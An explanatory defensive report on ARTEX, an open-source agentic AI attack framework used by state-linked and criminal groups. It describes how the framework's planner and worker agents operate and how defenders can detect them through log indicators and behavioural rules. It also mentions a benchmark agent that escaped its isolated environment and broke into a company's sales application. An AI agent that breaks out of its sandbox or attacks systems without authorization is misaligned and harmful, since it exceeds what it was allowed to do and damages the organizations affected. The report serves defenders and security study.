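# Defending against state use of the ARTEX AI attack framework

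## ARTEX, the groups reported to use it and the advice that followed

ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI models plan and carry out attacks on computer systems with little human direction. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organization has its own staff or hired specialists try to break into its systems so that it can fix weak points before attackers find them. ARTEX works just as well against systems whose owners haven't given permission. Attackers took it up within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). In October, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used it, and in November it reported use by more Chinese groups and two North Korean ones.

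Microsoft, Google, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of several countries have since published findings or advice on such attacks. The advice includes spotting the traces ARTEX leaves in logs, locking down cloud accounts, taking unneeded systems off the internet, planting decoys and automatically cutting off intruders.

Everything known about attackers' use of ARTEX comes from about four months of incidents. The code was published on 26 July 2026, and the FBI dates the first malicious campaigns to August. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* puts ARTEX's first appearance in the summer of 2025, a year too early.

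### How ARTEX works

Older security scanners run through a fixed list of checks. ARTEX, as Shivam points out in *ARTEX explained*, works towards a goal and chooses each step based on what earlier steps found. It does this with agents, which are AI models given a goal and tools to pursue it. Security agencies now call this type of software an agentic offensive framework (AOF). ARTEX is the best known; others include Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

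@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese report on Microsoft's analysis of 25 November, gives the fullest press account of the working cycle. The operator defines the target and what the attack should achieve. An AI model called the goals model splits the task into objectives whose completion the software can verify. A planner agent then reads a shared record of the systems and weaknesses found and issues a short instruction, which Microsoft calls an "intent". A worker agent carries out the instruction with a command line and ordinary attack tools, then adds its findings to the record. Each new entry restarts the planner. The cycle repeats until the agents reach the objective or hit a limit, then a reporter agent describes the weaknesses and how to reproduce them.

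The shared record has two parts, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*: a map of the target's domains, servers and services, and a log of every goal, step and weakness, linked to the systems concerned. The record lets the attack build on earlier findings. In an invented example, a worker lists a company's web addresses and finds a supplier portal that nobody has updated in years. The worker adds the portal to the record, and the planner requests a test of its login page. The test fails, but the page's code refers to a second server. That server is added to the record too, and the planner sends a worker to examine it, without a human having to notice the server or decide that it is worth investigating.

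Several workers can run at the same time, and when one gets in, ARTEX immediately sends more agents on to the next stage. The agents use familiar tools. ARTEX comes with thirteen, and operators often add others. Commonly reported ones include Nmap, which maps the machines on a network, and curl, which fetches data from web addresses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and operators can connect it to almost any model, including versions with their safeguards removed. Microsoft warned that, as a result, no single AI provider's controls can restrain ARTEX and no single company can see all of its activity, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

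### The six groups

In the 25 November analysis, Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet and Storm-3358. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups based in China and "Sleet" for those tied to North Korea (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). It uses "Storm" with a number for groups it is still learning about.

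Five of the six groups have a reported link to a state. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Microsoft describes Storm-0940 as "China-state aligned", which doesn't specify how closely any government directs it. Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning data theft by hacking, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

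Outlets describe Storm-3358 differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* counts it among the "Chinese-nexus" groups. But Microsoft had already described the group on 6 November. According to a Vietnamese report, CafeF's *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng*, Microsoft described it as a financially motivated group that operates from Cambodia and mainly targets financial institutions in Southeast Asia. Computertrends' *Nástroj pro penetrační testování slouží k útokům hackerů* gives the same account. This more specific description seems safer to rely on. The two descriptions may be compatible, since "nexus" is loose enough to cover criminals with Chinese connections, but nothing in Microsoft's account, as reported, indicates that Storm-3358 works for a state.

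The amount of public information varies widely by group. Storm-0940 has by far the best documented ARTEX campaign, which included the October intrusion at ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. Salt Typhoon is the most famous of the groups because of its break-ins at US telephone companies. The White House confirmed at least eight in December 2024. Those break-ins took place long before ARTEX existed, so they are evidence of the group's skill and interests but not of how it uses ARTEX. Crystal Typhoon, first noticed in late 2023, targets government networks and critical infrastructure, often through firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network.

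Press accounts of the November analysis name two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, but describe no ARTEX attack by either. Microsoft (2024) profiled Onyx Sleet, which other companies track as Andariel or APT45, as a group that mixes custom-built tools with open-source ones. Using a free framework from GitHub would fit that habit, but any claim about how North Korean operators use ARTEX is for now a guess.

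Microsoft's list is probably incomplete as well. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA, also with ties to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations, most of them government and defence bodies, in 11 days. CrowdStrike has its own naming scheme, so it is unclear whether VAPOR PANDA is one of Microsoft's six groups.

### Old techniques at a new price

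Microsoft found that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". It runs tools and methods that penetration testers already had. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached the same view of AOFs in general, that they increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to basic failings such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. Google's researchers called the current use of these frameworks unsophisticated but effective.

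A repair that keeps out a human attacker also keeps out ARTEX, so defenders can start work without inventing a new kind of defence. But every defence also relies on an assumption about how much time and effort an attacker will spend, and ARTEX undermines that assumption.

In some of its attacks, Storm-0940 took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning control of an account that can change other accounts, permissions or security settings. The FBI and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, have both cited a figure of under three hours. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI drew on Microsoft's data, so these should not count as three separate observations. Other attacks were faster. Microsoft saw an agent go in five minutes from searching GitHub for leaked passwords and keys to taking data from Azure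 Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store their secrets. In a case Google described involving one of these frameworks, attackers needed 15 minutes to get from one compromised account to deep access. These are the striking cases, and nobody has published an average. In a slower intrusion, attackers took about 44 hours to compromise some ten cloud accounts before anyone detected them. In most of these examples, a security team that read its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop the attackers.

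Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that in one campaign the agents exchanged 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives, or close to 1,400 per objective, with no further prompting once the operator had set the goals. Despite this persistence, the campaign, which sought cryptocurrency, earned nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. It still recorded 230 findings, which matter to defenders whose systems are among them even though the attacker made no money. Many organizations have relied, without ever deciding to, on certain routes into their networks being too tedious for a person to follow, but agents do follow them.

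Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and saved their attention for valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Cheap computing removes that limit. The NCSC observed attackers pairing the frameworks with inexpensive open models or with access to AI services bought from illegal resellers, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The FBI is concerned that small groups and beginners can now run several complex campaigns at once.

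Salt Typhoon is already skilled, so the most likely benefit to a state group is being able to attack more targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that VAPOR PANDA had gone on to operate inside nine of its roughly 200 targets, with a human operator directing the agents at key decisions. Most of Storm-0940's targeting also failed. When each attempt takes very few resources, a confirmed success rate below 5% is still worthwhile, and an intelligence service can try organizations it would once have left alone.

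### The guidance, by date

The main documents appeared within six weeks of one another, and they differ in kind.

- 21 October: Microsoft published a post on its security blog about a single campaign, that of Storm-0940. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* quotes it at length. Two further Microsoft reports followed, on 5 November about searches of GitHub for leaked secrets and on 6 November about Storm-3358.
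- 30 October: Google Threat Intelligence Group published research on AOFs that attackers had used in intrusions its staff were called in to investigate.
- 13 November: the FBI issued a FLASH, a short technical warning to organizations that may become targets. It describes attackers' methods, lists traces to search for, recommends controls and asks victims to report incidents. It carries the marking TLP:CLEAR, which NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* explains as permission to share it without restriction.
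- 24 November: the UK's NCSC published a blog post with practical advice for security teams, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* sets out as an eight-point plan.
- 25 November: Microsoft published its technical analysis of ARTEX itself, covering how the software is built, what it can do, how to detect it and how to limit the damage.
- 25 November: the Cloud Security Alliance released *The Third Wave*, a draft strategy briefing for the people who run security programmes. It came out of an emergency session of more than 800 security chiefs, incident responders and others, four days after the FBI's warning, as Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* describes.
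- 30 November: CISA issued an alert to government bodies and critical infrastructure organizations, urging them to reduce their exposure, improve detection and rehearse their response to an intrusion.

Microsoft has the most detailed evidence because many of the attacks ran through its cloud services, but it also recommends security products it sells, including the automatic attack disruption in Defender XDR. CISA has no products to sell and has responded to "numerous incidents", but it has not said how many or named the federal agencies affected. The Alliance's briefing is a hurried collection of what practitioners told one another, some of them soon after an attack. It is a good source on the problems attacks cause, but a weaker one on which remedies work.

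The recommendations overlap heavily. Nearly everyone advises exposing fewer systems to the internet, tightening limits on what each account may do, and fixing known weaknesses faster. CISA also recommends phishing-resistant logins, segmented networks, and central logs that intruders cannot tamper with. The Swiss agency adds regular penetration tests, and the Irish and British agencies recommend decoys for the AI agents and limits on creating new accounts.

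Hardly any of this advice depends on who is attacking. The FBI named no government in its warning, and its examples include both the ConnectWise case and a financially motivated theft of data from South Korean financial institutions. It added an instruction for ConnectWise-related activity, to search logs back to at least 1 October, but that concerns when the intrusion happened, not who was behind it. Everyone gets much the same advice because the same free software produces much the same traffic for a spy as for a thief, and a defender often cannot tell them apart during an attack. TechRadar reports that intruders who apparently used ARTEX stole data from three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and that they remain unidentified. ARTEX can also cause a break-in when its operator is not hostile. A researcher running it in a benchmark test lost control of an agent, which got out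 of its isolated environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers. WorkOS responded by taking its internal tools off the internet and replacing the credentials for connected services, steps that would have worked equally well against Storm-0940.

The intruder's identity may matter more once they are inside. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, high-level access to the cloud systems of many organizations, of a kind that can survive a clean-up. A group collecting intelligence usually has a reason to come back, while a thief who has the money may not, so an organization with grounds to suspect a state should search longer and more thoroughly for whatever the agents left behind.

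## Fixed indicators and how easily attackers change them

An indicator is a fixed trace of an attacker that a defender can look for, such as an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), a malicious file or a piece of text in a web request. Security teams often call these "indicators of compromise", but many show only that someone attempted an attack.

A team can search its existing logs for an indicator to learn whether the attacker visited before anyone knew what to look for. It can also load the indicator into a firewall or similar filter to block or flag new traffic that matches. A search may take minutes and a blocking rule may be a single line, so searching and blocking are a sensible first response to a new warning.

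Mistakes do more harm in blocking than in searching. A search that turns up harmless traffic wastes some of an analyst's time, while a bad blocking rule shuts out customers. Blocking also gives the attacker information, which a silent alert does not. ARTEX agents adapt to what they find, so an agent that is blocked may retry the same request under another name.

### The published traces

The most specific traces of ARTEX are two user-agent strings, which programs send to identify themselves when they request web pages. According to @IT, Microsoft found that ARTEX sends "artex-enrich/*" by default when it fetches pages to extract their titles, and that its built-in tool for fetching web content sends "norma/*". The asterisk stands for whatever follows the slash, by convention a version number.

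The ordinary attack tools that ARTEX runs can also leave marks of their own, as Microsoft noted. *Suspicious User Agent*, from the network-monitoring company ExtraHop, explains that some penetration-testing programs can be identified by the user-agent string they send while scanning. These marks are weaker evidence of ARTEX because other people use the same tools. Curl, for example, identifies itself as "curl" by default, and many harmless scripts that use it send the same name.

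The FBI's FLASH of 13 November also contains indicators, according to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. The FBI is still collecting more, so defenders should assume the published list is incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists what the FBI wants from victims, including traces of the attackers' servers, sign-in records, application activity, signs of which AI services the attackers used, and anything they left behind to keep their access.

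### A log search, step by step

Take an invented manufacturer that runs a website for its suppliers. On 26 November an analyst there reads about Microsoft's findings and wants to know whether ARTEX has visited. The web server writes one line to its log for every request, and one of those lines looks like this:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [14/Oct/2026:02:11:07 +0000] "GET /suppliers/login HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "artex-enrich/1.0"
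```

It gives the sender's address, the time, the page requested, the server's reply code (200 means it delivered the page), the size of the reply, the page the visitor came from (none here) and the user-agent string.

The analyst first checks that the log includes these strings, because the widely used "common" log format leaves them out. The analyst then sets the date range, which should go back to 26 July, when the ARTEX code appeared. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the oldest entry dates from 27 October and the line above is already gone.

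The analyst then searches for both strings, but only in the user-agent field. "Norma" means a rule or standard in Spanish and Italian, so many harmless sites have "/norma/" in their page addresses, and a search of whole log lines would return every visit to those pages.

Suppose the search finds 60 requests from 203.0.113.24, all within a minute. The analyst then pulls up every other request from that address, whatever string it used, and finds 400 more labeled as coming from Chrome. The most worrying are the several sent to a file upload page. A search for the two ARTEX strings alone would have missed these requests. The analyst can also check which other addresses requested the same obscure pages that night, and whether new files appeared on the server afterwards.

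The logs need copying before they expire or someone starts cleaning up. Soha reports that the FBI advises organizations to preserve sign-in records and technical evidence before revoking stolen credentials, but not to delay urgent containment to do so.

A match on "artex-enrich" is good evidence that somebody pointed ARTEX, or a copy of it, at the site, because ordinary software would not normally use that name. It isn't proof, since anyone can put the string in another program. It also doesn't show that the attack worked. In the example, the server returned a login page, as it would to any visitor. The match doesn't identify the operator either, because a spy, a thief and a curious student will all send the same text if they keep the default settings.

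The operator could be a tester hired by the manufacturer. A tester who runs ARTEX unmodified produces the same log lines as an intruder, so the analyst can tell them apart only by checking the paperwork for the test. If the manufacturer booked a test for the week of 12 October and the tester listed 203.0.113.24 as a source address, the test explains the log lines. If the dates match but the address doesn't, someone should telephone the tester, because a real attacker may have struck in the same week.

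A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The operator may have changed the strings, or the agents may have worked mostly through other tools. Some of the best-known ARTEX activity never involved a victim's own web server. Storm-0940 tried passwords against Microsoft 365 accounts, and those attempts appear in the sign-in records of Microsoft's cloud. The five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault also ran through cloud services. A company attacked in either way could search its web logs thoroughly and find no sign of it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that no attack took place, though a match still deserves investigation the same day.

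### Why the traces go stale

Changing a user-agent string takes almost no effort. In curl it takes one command-line option, and anyone with the ARTEX source code can edit the defaults. Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, reported that attackers "can and do vary" their addresses and strings, especially to get past simple blocking.

The habit of faking an identity is much older than ARTEX. Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) found that automated programs make roughly half of all web requests and that a growing number fake their identity. In a discussion of such bots on the Linux news site LWN (2025), the site's editor dismissed the user-agent as "a fully attacker-controlled string". Another participant replied that bot writers usually paste in the string from their own browser. This can backfire, because a visitor that claims to be Chrome but doesn't act like Chrome looks suspicious.

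Van Boxem and colleagues build on a similar idea by combining the string with clues from requests for the favicon, the small site icon that browsers usually fetch automatically. They tested the method on more than 4.6 million requests. It needs only standard server logs, so a small organization could plausibly use it, though the defender is then judging a visitor's behavior as well as how it identifies itself.

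Operators who leave the defaults unchanged are probably careless. Check Point found ten open ARTEX databases, which shows that some operators are. Salt Typhoon has far more practice at staying hidden. Defenders who search for the two strings will probably catch more criminals and beginners than state groups, although a skilled operator can still forget to change a setting.

IP addresses are no more durable. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes how the group used passwords obtained through a network of compromised devices called CovertNetwork-1658. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords against many accounts. When the attempts come from hijacked devices, blocking an address may inconvenience the device's innocent owner, while the attacker moves on to the next device. The post predates ARTEX, so it isn't evidence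 of how the group routed its attacks in 2026, but Storm-0940 could already change addresses without an AI framework.

Blocking whole countries works poorly too. Check Point found that 54% of the live ARTEX servers it identified were in the United States and 6% in China, IT-Online reports. An American company that blocked all Chinese addresses would not block most of those servers. Even blocking every one of them could miss attacks, because an operator can send the traffic through other machines.

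Renamed copies cause a different problem. Other people already had copies of the code when the original developer withdrew it in October, and some have since changed them. ScopeWeaver is a localized version. AntiFox is a clone that attackers used to steal login details and get into Amazon cloud accounts, according to TechRadar. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Infrawatch, a cybersecurity company, had counted more than 130 variants by 24 November.

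Developers who rename a program often replace the old name throughout its code, which could change "artex-enrich" even if they weren't trying to evade detection. "Norma" may be more likely to survive a renaming because it doesn't contain the product's name. Neither string is a reliable test for ScopeWeaver or AntiFox unless someone has checked what that particular copy sends. Keeping a list of strings current for more than 130 variants would take a lot of work, and an operator could make any entry useless by editing one line.

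Old indicators still have some use for searching past logs, because changing a string in December doesn't alter what a victim's server recorded in October. A team that receives a new indicator should search its old logs for it, even if it expects the indicator to stop working within days.

### What the internet-wide counts measure

Several companies have scanned the internet for ARTEX, mostly by looking for its console, the web page where an operator sets goals and follows the agents' progress. Some news reports have treated the results as estimates of how many attackers there are.

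Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found 1,465 machines with a console open to the internet. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* dates the count to 4 November, a day before Check Point published its own figures.

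| Who counted | When (2026) | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 4 November | 1,465 | Machines with an exposed ARTEX console |
| Censys | 4 November | About 815 | The same, without the 650 or so in identical hosting |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | 1,608 | Live ARTEX installations open to the public |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | 2,557 | Systems that host ARTEX or once did |
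| Arete | After 13 November | About 4,100 | IP addresses that may host ARTEX |
| Infrawatch | 24 November | More than 130 | Variants of the software |

The FBI's warning cited "more than 1,600" exposed consoles and credited researchers without naming them. The number seems to have come from Check Point, whose count of 1,608 fits the FBI's wording and whom Shivam credits with the figure. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* relays a report that it came from Censys, which looks like a mix-up because Censys counted 1,465.

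None of these numbers is a count of attackers, because one person can run several consoles. Check Point watched a single operator run two in parallel for about two weeks, seeking certificates for signing iPhone apps. Some consoles belong to people with permission to use them, as Silas Cutler of Censys pointed out in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Others may be idle. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* opens by calling all of the roughly 1,500 installations malicious, but later says that threat actors set up "at least some" of them.

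The scans also miss installations, because ARTEX doesn't need a console that outsiders can reach, and a careful operator would keep the console behind a firewall. State groups are probably underrepresented in the scans for that reason, though nobody can measure by how much.

Censys found one rough sign of bad intent. On 155 of the 1,465 machines (10.6%), ARTEX appeared alongside at least one other program that Censys classes as a threat. Those programs include Cobalt Strike, which legitimate testers also use, so the 10.6% isn't a minimum for malicious use. It isn't a maximum either, because an attacker may run ARTEX on a machine with nothing else on it.

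The counts are even weaker evidence about victims. A single console can attack hundreds of organizations or none, and most attempts may fail. The locations are those of the servers, so the large American share doesn't mean that Americans are the main targets. Infrawatch also counted variants of the software, but a variant might have anywhere from one user, its author, to a thousand. Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November. More attacks could explain that, but so could the publicity in October, which gave researchers and defenders a reason to install ARTEX and study it.

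Defenders may find the individual servers in these scans more useful than the totals. In the campaign against South Korean financial institutions, which began in late September, the attackers left folders containing their prompts and ARTEX settings open on the internet. Censys later found that the folders had been open since mid-August. Someone who spotted them then could have given the banks an address to watch weeks before the attacks started, although this would have helped only if the attackers used the same server in the attacks.

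## Detecting ARTEX by its behaviour

An operator can change the text that identifies ARTEX in about a minute. Changing the attack itself is harder, because the agents still have to look for a way in, try it and act on the result, and each step leaves log entries. Behavioural detection searches those entries for what an intruder does and how fast, regardless of the name or address the traffic carries. @IT reports that Microsoft, in its analysis of 25 November, called bursts of activity at machine speed the most reliable signal of ARTEX.

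### Why the attacks come in bursts

ARTEX's workers run in parallel, and a worker whose attempt fails usually changes a detail and tries again. For example, a worker testing whether a website's search box passes text straight to the database may send a stray quotation mark, then an encoded version, then a version written for a different database product, all within a few seconds, while a second worker tests the login page. When an attempt succeeds and ARTEX sends in more agents, the log shows a cluster of varied failures, then a success, then almost immediately a different kind of activity. ARTEX doesn't disguise its traffic by default, so much of it can come from a single address.

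Ordinary scanners are fast too, but their fixed lists of checks don't produce this pattern of adjusted retries.

The agents' mistakes also leave traces in the logs. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, which covers Google's findings of 30 October, describes an attack in which intruders used valid credentials to enter a Linux business application. The agents tried to use the database's logging feature to write a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands through a web page. The attempt left 240 log events, including errors suggesting that several agents were working on the same task and overwriting one another's files. After each error, ARTEX rewrote its scripts and tried again.

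### Where each kind of activity appears

Microsoft sorted the behaviour it had observed by November into eight areas. The table pairs each area with the logs that would normally record it.

| Area | Logs to check | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | Firewall and network traffic logs | One source trying many machines or services within seconds |
| Web reconnaissance | Web server logs | Downloads of a site's JavaScript files, then requests for addresses mentioned only inside them |
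| Web attacks | Web server, web firewall and application error logs | Many variants of one malicious input to the same page, with a run of errors and then a normal reply |
| Credential attacks | Sign-in logs | A few passwords tried against many accounts, especially if one attempt works |
| Persistence | File-change and web server logs | A new script in a public folder, then outside requests to that script |
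| Credential access | File-access, database and Windows domain controller logs | A web server's account reading private keys or password files, a full database export, or one user requesting tickets for many services |
| Lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine) | Internal traffic logs and sign-in logs on each machine | One account signing in to a string of machines it has never used |
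| Cloud identity abuse | Cloud sign-in, audit and Microsoft Graph logs | Listing of users and permissions, then a new credential, a privileged role or reads of stored secrets |

Web reconnaissance is easy to mistake for normal browsing at first, since every visitor's browser downloads the site's JavaScript files. An ordinary browser then contacts only the addresses needed for the features the visitor uses, while an agent extracts all the addresses from the code and tries them one after another, including some that no button on the site leads to.

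The service tickets in the credential access row relate to Kerberoasting. On a Windows network, a signed-in user can ask the domain controller, the server that manages accounts, for tickets to services. Part of each ticket is encrypted with a key derived from that service account's password. An attacker collects the tickets and guesses the passwords on a separate computer, where the victim has no logs, so the ticket requests may be the victim's only chance to notice the attack. An employee's account that requests tickets to 40 services in five seconds is worth investigating, even though the server allows each request.

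Some of these logs are off by default. Many systems don't record who reads a file, because the volume would be enormous. A team can limit the recording to a few sensitive files, such as the ".env" files in which web applications often keep passwords, and "/etc/shadow", where Linux stores users' passwords in protected form. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's cloud, has an activity log that customers must also enable before an attack, or they will have no Graph records to preserve afterward. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026), Microsoft told affected organizations to preserve their sign-in, audit and Graph logs before changing anything.

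@IT reports that once inside a server, the agents often run certutil, curl, wget or netcat to start a web shell or install remote-control software. Certutil manages certificates on Windows but can also download files, as curl and wget do, and netcat opens a direct connection to another machine. Because all four are legitimate programs, an alert every time one of them ran would be useless in most companies.

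The program that started the tool is more informative. Logs of new processes can record this "parent" alongside the program itself. An administrator who uses curl normally starts it from a command shell. If the web server's process opens a command shell and runs certutil with an outside address, somebody may be sending the server commands through the website. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, has published a rule that detects web servers starting command shells. The rule is written in Sigma, a format that many log systems can translate into their own search language. Some web applications start other programs for good reasons, such as converting an uploaded image, so a team should run the rule over a few weeks of old logs and note the exceptions before using it for live alerts.

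### The rules from Google and Microsoft

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google has deployed "behavioral and volumetric" rules for ARTEX through its security operations team. Volumetric rules count events, such as the requests made each minute. Behavioural rules match particular actions or combinations of actions.

Microsoft's Defender has an alert called "Application self-assigned Global Administrator role". A Global Administrator can change almost anything in a tenant, which is one organization's separate environment in Microsoft's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, the security company Huntress saw an application give itself this role in one customer's tenant on 15 October, during the ConnectWise campaign. A team could build a similar check from the directory's audit log:

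1. Find every entry that records a new member of an administrator role.
2. Keep the entries in which the role is Global Administrator.
3. Keep those in which an application identity, rather than a person, made the change.
4. Compare the identity that made the change with the one that received the role, and raise an alert if they match.

The check can run as a detection rule on new log entries as they arrive, or as a hunting query, a one-off search of past logs. It needs only one event, so the attacker's speed, address and choice of tool don't matter. False alarms should be rare because few applications legitimately need to give themselves the most powerful role in the organization.

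An attacker who controls two applications can evade this check by using the first to promote the second, because step four then finds no match. Without that step, the check returns every case in which an application granted the top role. In most organizations that list should be short enough for someone to read. Either way, the alert arrives after the attacker has the role, so it is useful only if someone can remove the role quickly.

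### What a volume threshold misses

A recent case from Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how little activity a fast intrusion may need. One server in AWS's large network of decoys imitated an MCP server, a connector that lets AI models use outside tools. Clubic (2026) reports that an AI agent read the decoy's list of tools, which had no public documentation, and within 348 milliseconds had picked out the one that supplied fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds, opened a second connection and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a single syntax error. AWS didn't say that the agent ran on ARTEX, so the case is evidence of what an attacking agent can do, but we can't infer ARTEX's usual pace from it.

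A company might raise an alert when one credential makes 100 requests in a minute. The agent averaged 7.4 actions a minute and took fewer than 100 in total during those 12.7 minutes, so if each action was logged as one request, it could not have triggered the alert.

Lowering the limit to seven requests a minute would flag the agent, but also much of the company's own staff, because opening one page of a cloud console can generate dozens of requests. A shorter window helps in some cases. @IT reports that Google recorded an agent generating 27 events in 23 seconds while checking permissions in an AWS account. A limit of 20 events in 30 seconds would catch that activity, which a limit of 100 a minute would miss. But a company's own installation scripts can easily work that fast too.

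The right detection threshold also depends on how many tenants the defender can see. In the ConnectWise campaign, the agents used four stolen application credentials to make more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. They worked through customers' tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Microsoft could see a burst, but a single customer might have seen only one sign-in by a backup application it already trusted.

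Counting actions still catches some attacks. In other intrusions that Google described, agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's Windows directory and used a business application's normal notification feature to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees. The emails involved no malware for antivirus to find, but an hourly limit on notifications would have flagged them.

Quieter intrusions are easier to detect by the combination of actions than by their number. In the AWS decoy, the agent set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, mapped the storage and accounts, requested a key to Amazon's AI model service and then tried five ways of getting the fake data out. A rule could flag a credential used from an unfamiliar address if, within 15 minutes, it is used both to list several kinds of resource and to create something that would outlast the session, such as a scheduled task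 or a new key. The agent would have triggered this rule long before its 94th action.

Security Arsenal has published an experimental rule of this kind, which looks for a burst of read-only requests followed immediately by a change to privileges. The fixed order is a weakness. The AWS agent created its scheduled tasks before it mapped the accounts, so a rule that required the read-only requests to come first could have missed the tasks and fired, if at all, only on the later request for a key. In a post of 1 December on CyberStrikeAI, another of these frameworks, Microsoft similarly advised defenders to assume that the stages of an attack may overlap, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*. A rule that triggers when all the actions occur within the window, in any order, is probably safer.

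A failed attempt followed by a different method is a sequence worth keeping as a detection signal. The AWS agent changed its approach each time an attempt to remove data failed. In the CyberStrikeAI case, the attackers had broken into an internet provider, and when its network blocked their outgoing connections, they worked out the problem and set up a relay through another machine within minutes. Microsoft argued that nobody could have scripted this response because nobody could have predicted the block.

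The pauses help to show what kind of intruder made such a change. A person can respond to an unexpected error but needs time to read it, while a script can act in milliseconds but follows steps written beforehand. AWS reasoned that a human would have taken hours to understand unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake during the session. AWS still had only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was autonomous, and Microsoft didn't claim full autonomy for the CyberStrikeAI operation. A security team has to remove the intruder in either case, so it can leave that question for later.

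Behaviour is also a poor guide to which tool the attacker used. Microsoft linked the intrusion at the internet provider to CyberStrikeAI through a fixed indicator, a web address the attackers had contacted. The operator has since replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same servers with a modified ARTEX called "Hounded". A rule based on overlapping stages and quick changes of method could still work after that switch, but one written for CyberStrikeAI's console might not.

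### Are these attacks easy to see?

Britain's NCSC said that agentic frameworks "trade stealth for speed". They generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, which makes them easier to detect, according to Help Net Security. Google similarly said that they "trade stealth for velocity" (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, 2026) and pointed to the traces they leave in traffic and code.

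Both have watched many attacks, and the log evidence supports them, but the known cases are a biased sample because investigators can only study intrusions that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many agents got in and left undetected.

Even some of the known attacks went unnoticed for a long time. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that the 44-hour intrusion took place at Barracuda, a security company, and began with an unused cloud key. The attackers compromised about one account every four hours on average, which is too slow to trigger a burst alert at any reasonable threshold.

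The most noticeable activity may also matter least. Storm-0940's password spraying in October produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft also found no resulting access tokens, Graph calls or directory changes. It is useful for any team that finds many failed sign-ins to check for all three. The stolen ConnectWise credentials worked without any password guessing, so a team that focused on the failed sign-ins could have missed the successful ones.

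An attack that is easy to detect can still succeed if it moves faster than the defenders respond. At the internet provider, the attackers were querying subscriber records seven minutes after their first detected activity, and by the thirteenth minute they had placed web shells on three more servers. The 15-minute intrusion that Google described was the fastest in the Storm-0940 campaign, where attackers usually took about four hours to get as deep. A team that reads its alerts within an hour has a fair chance of stopping a typical intrusion in that campaign, but almost no chance of stopping one that takes 15 minutes.

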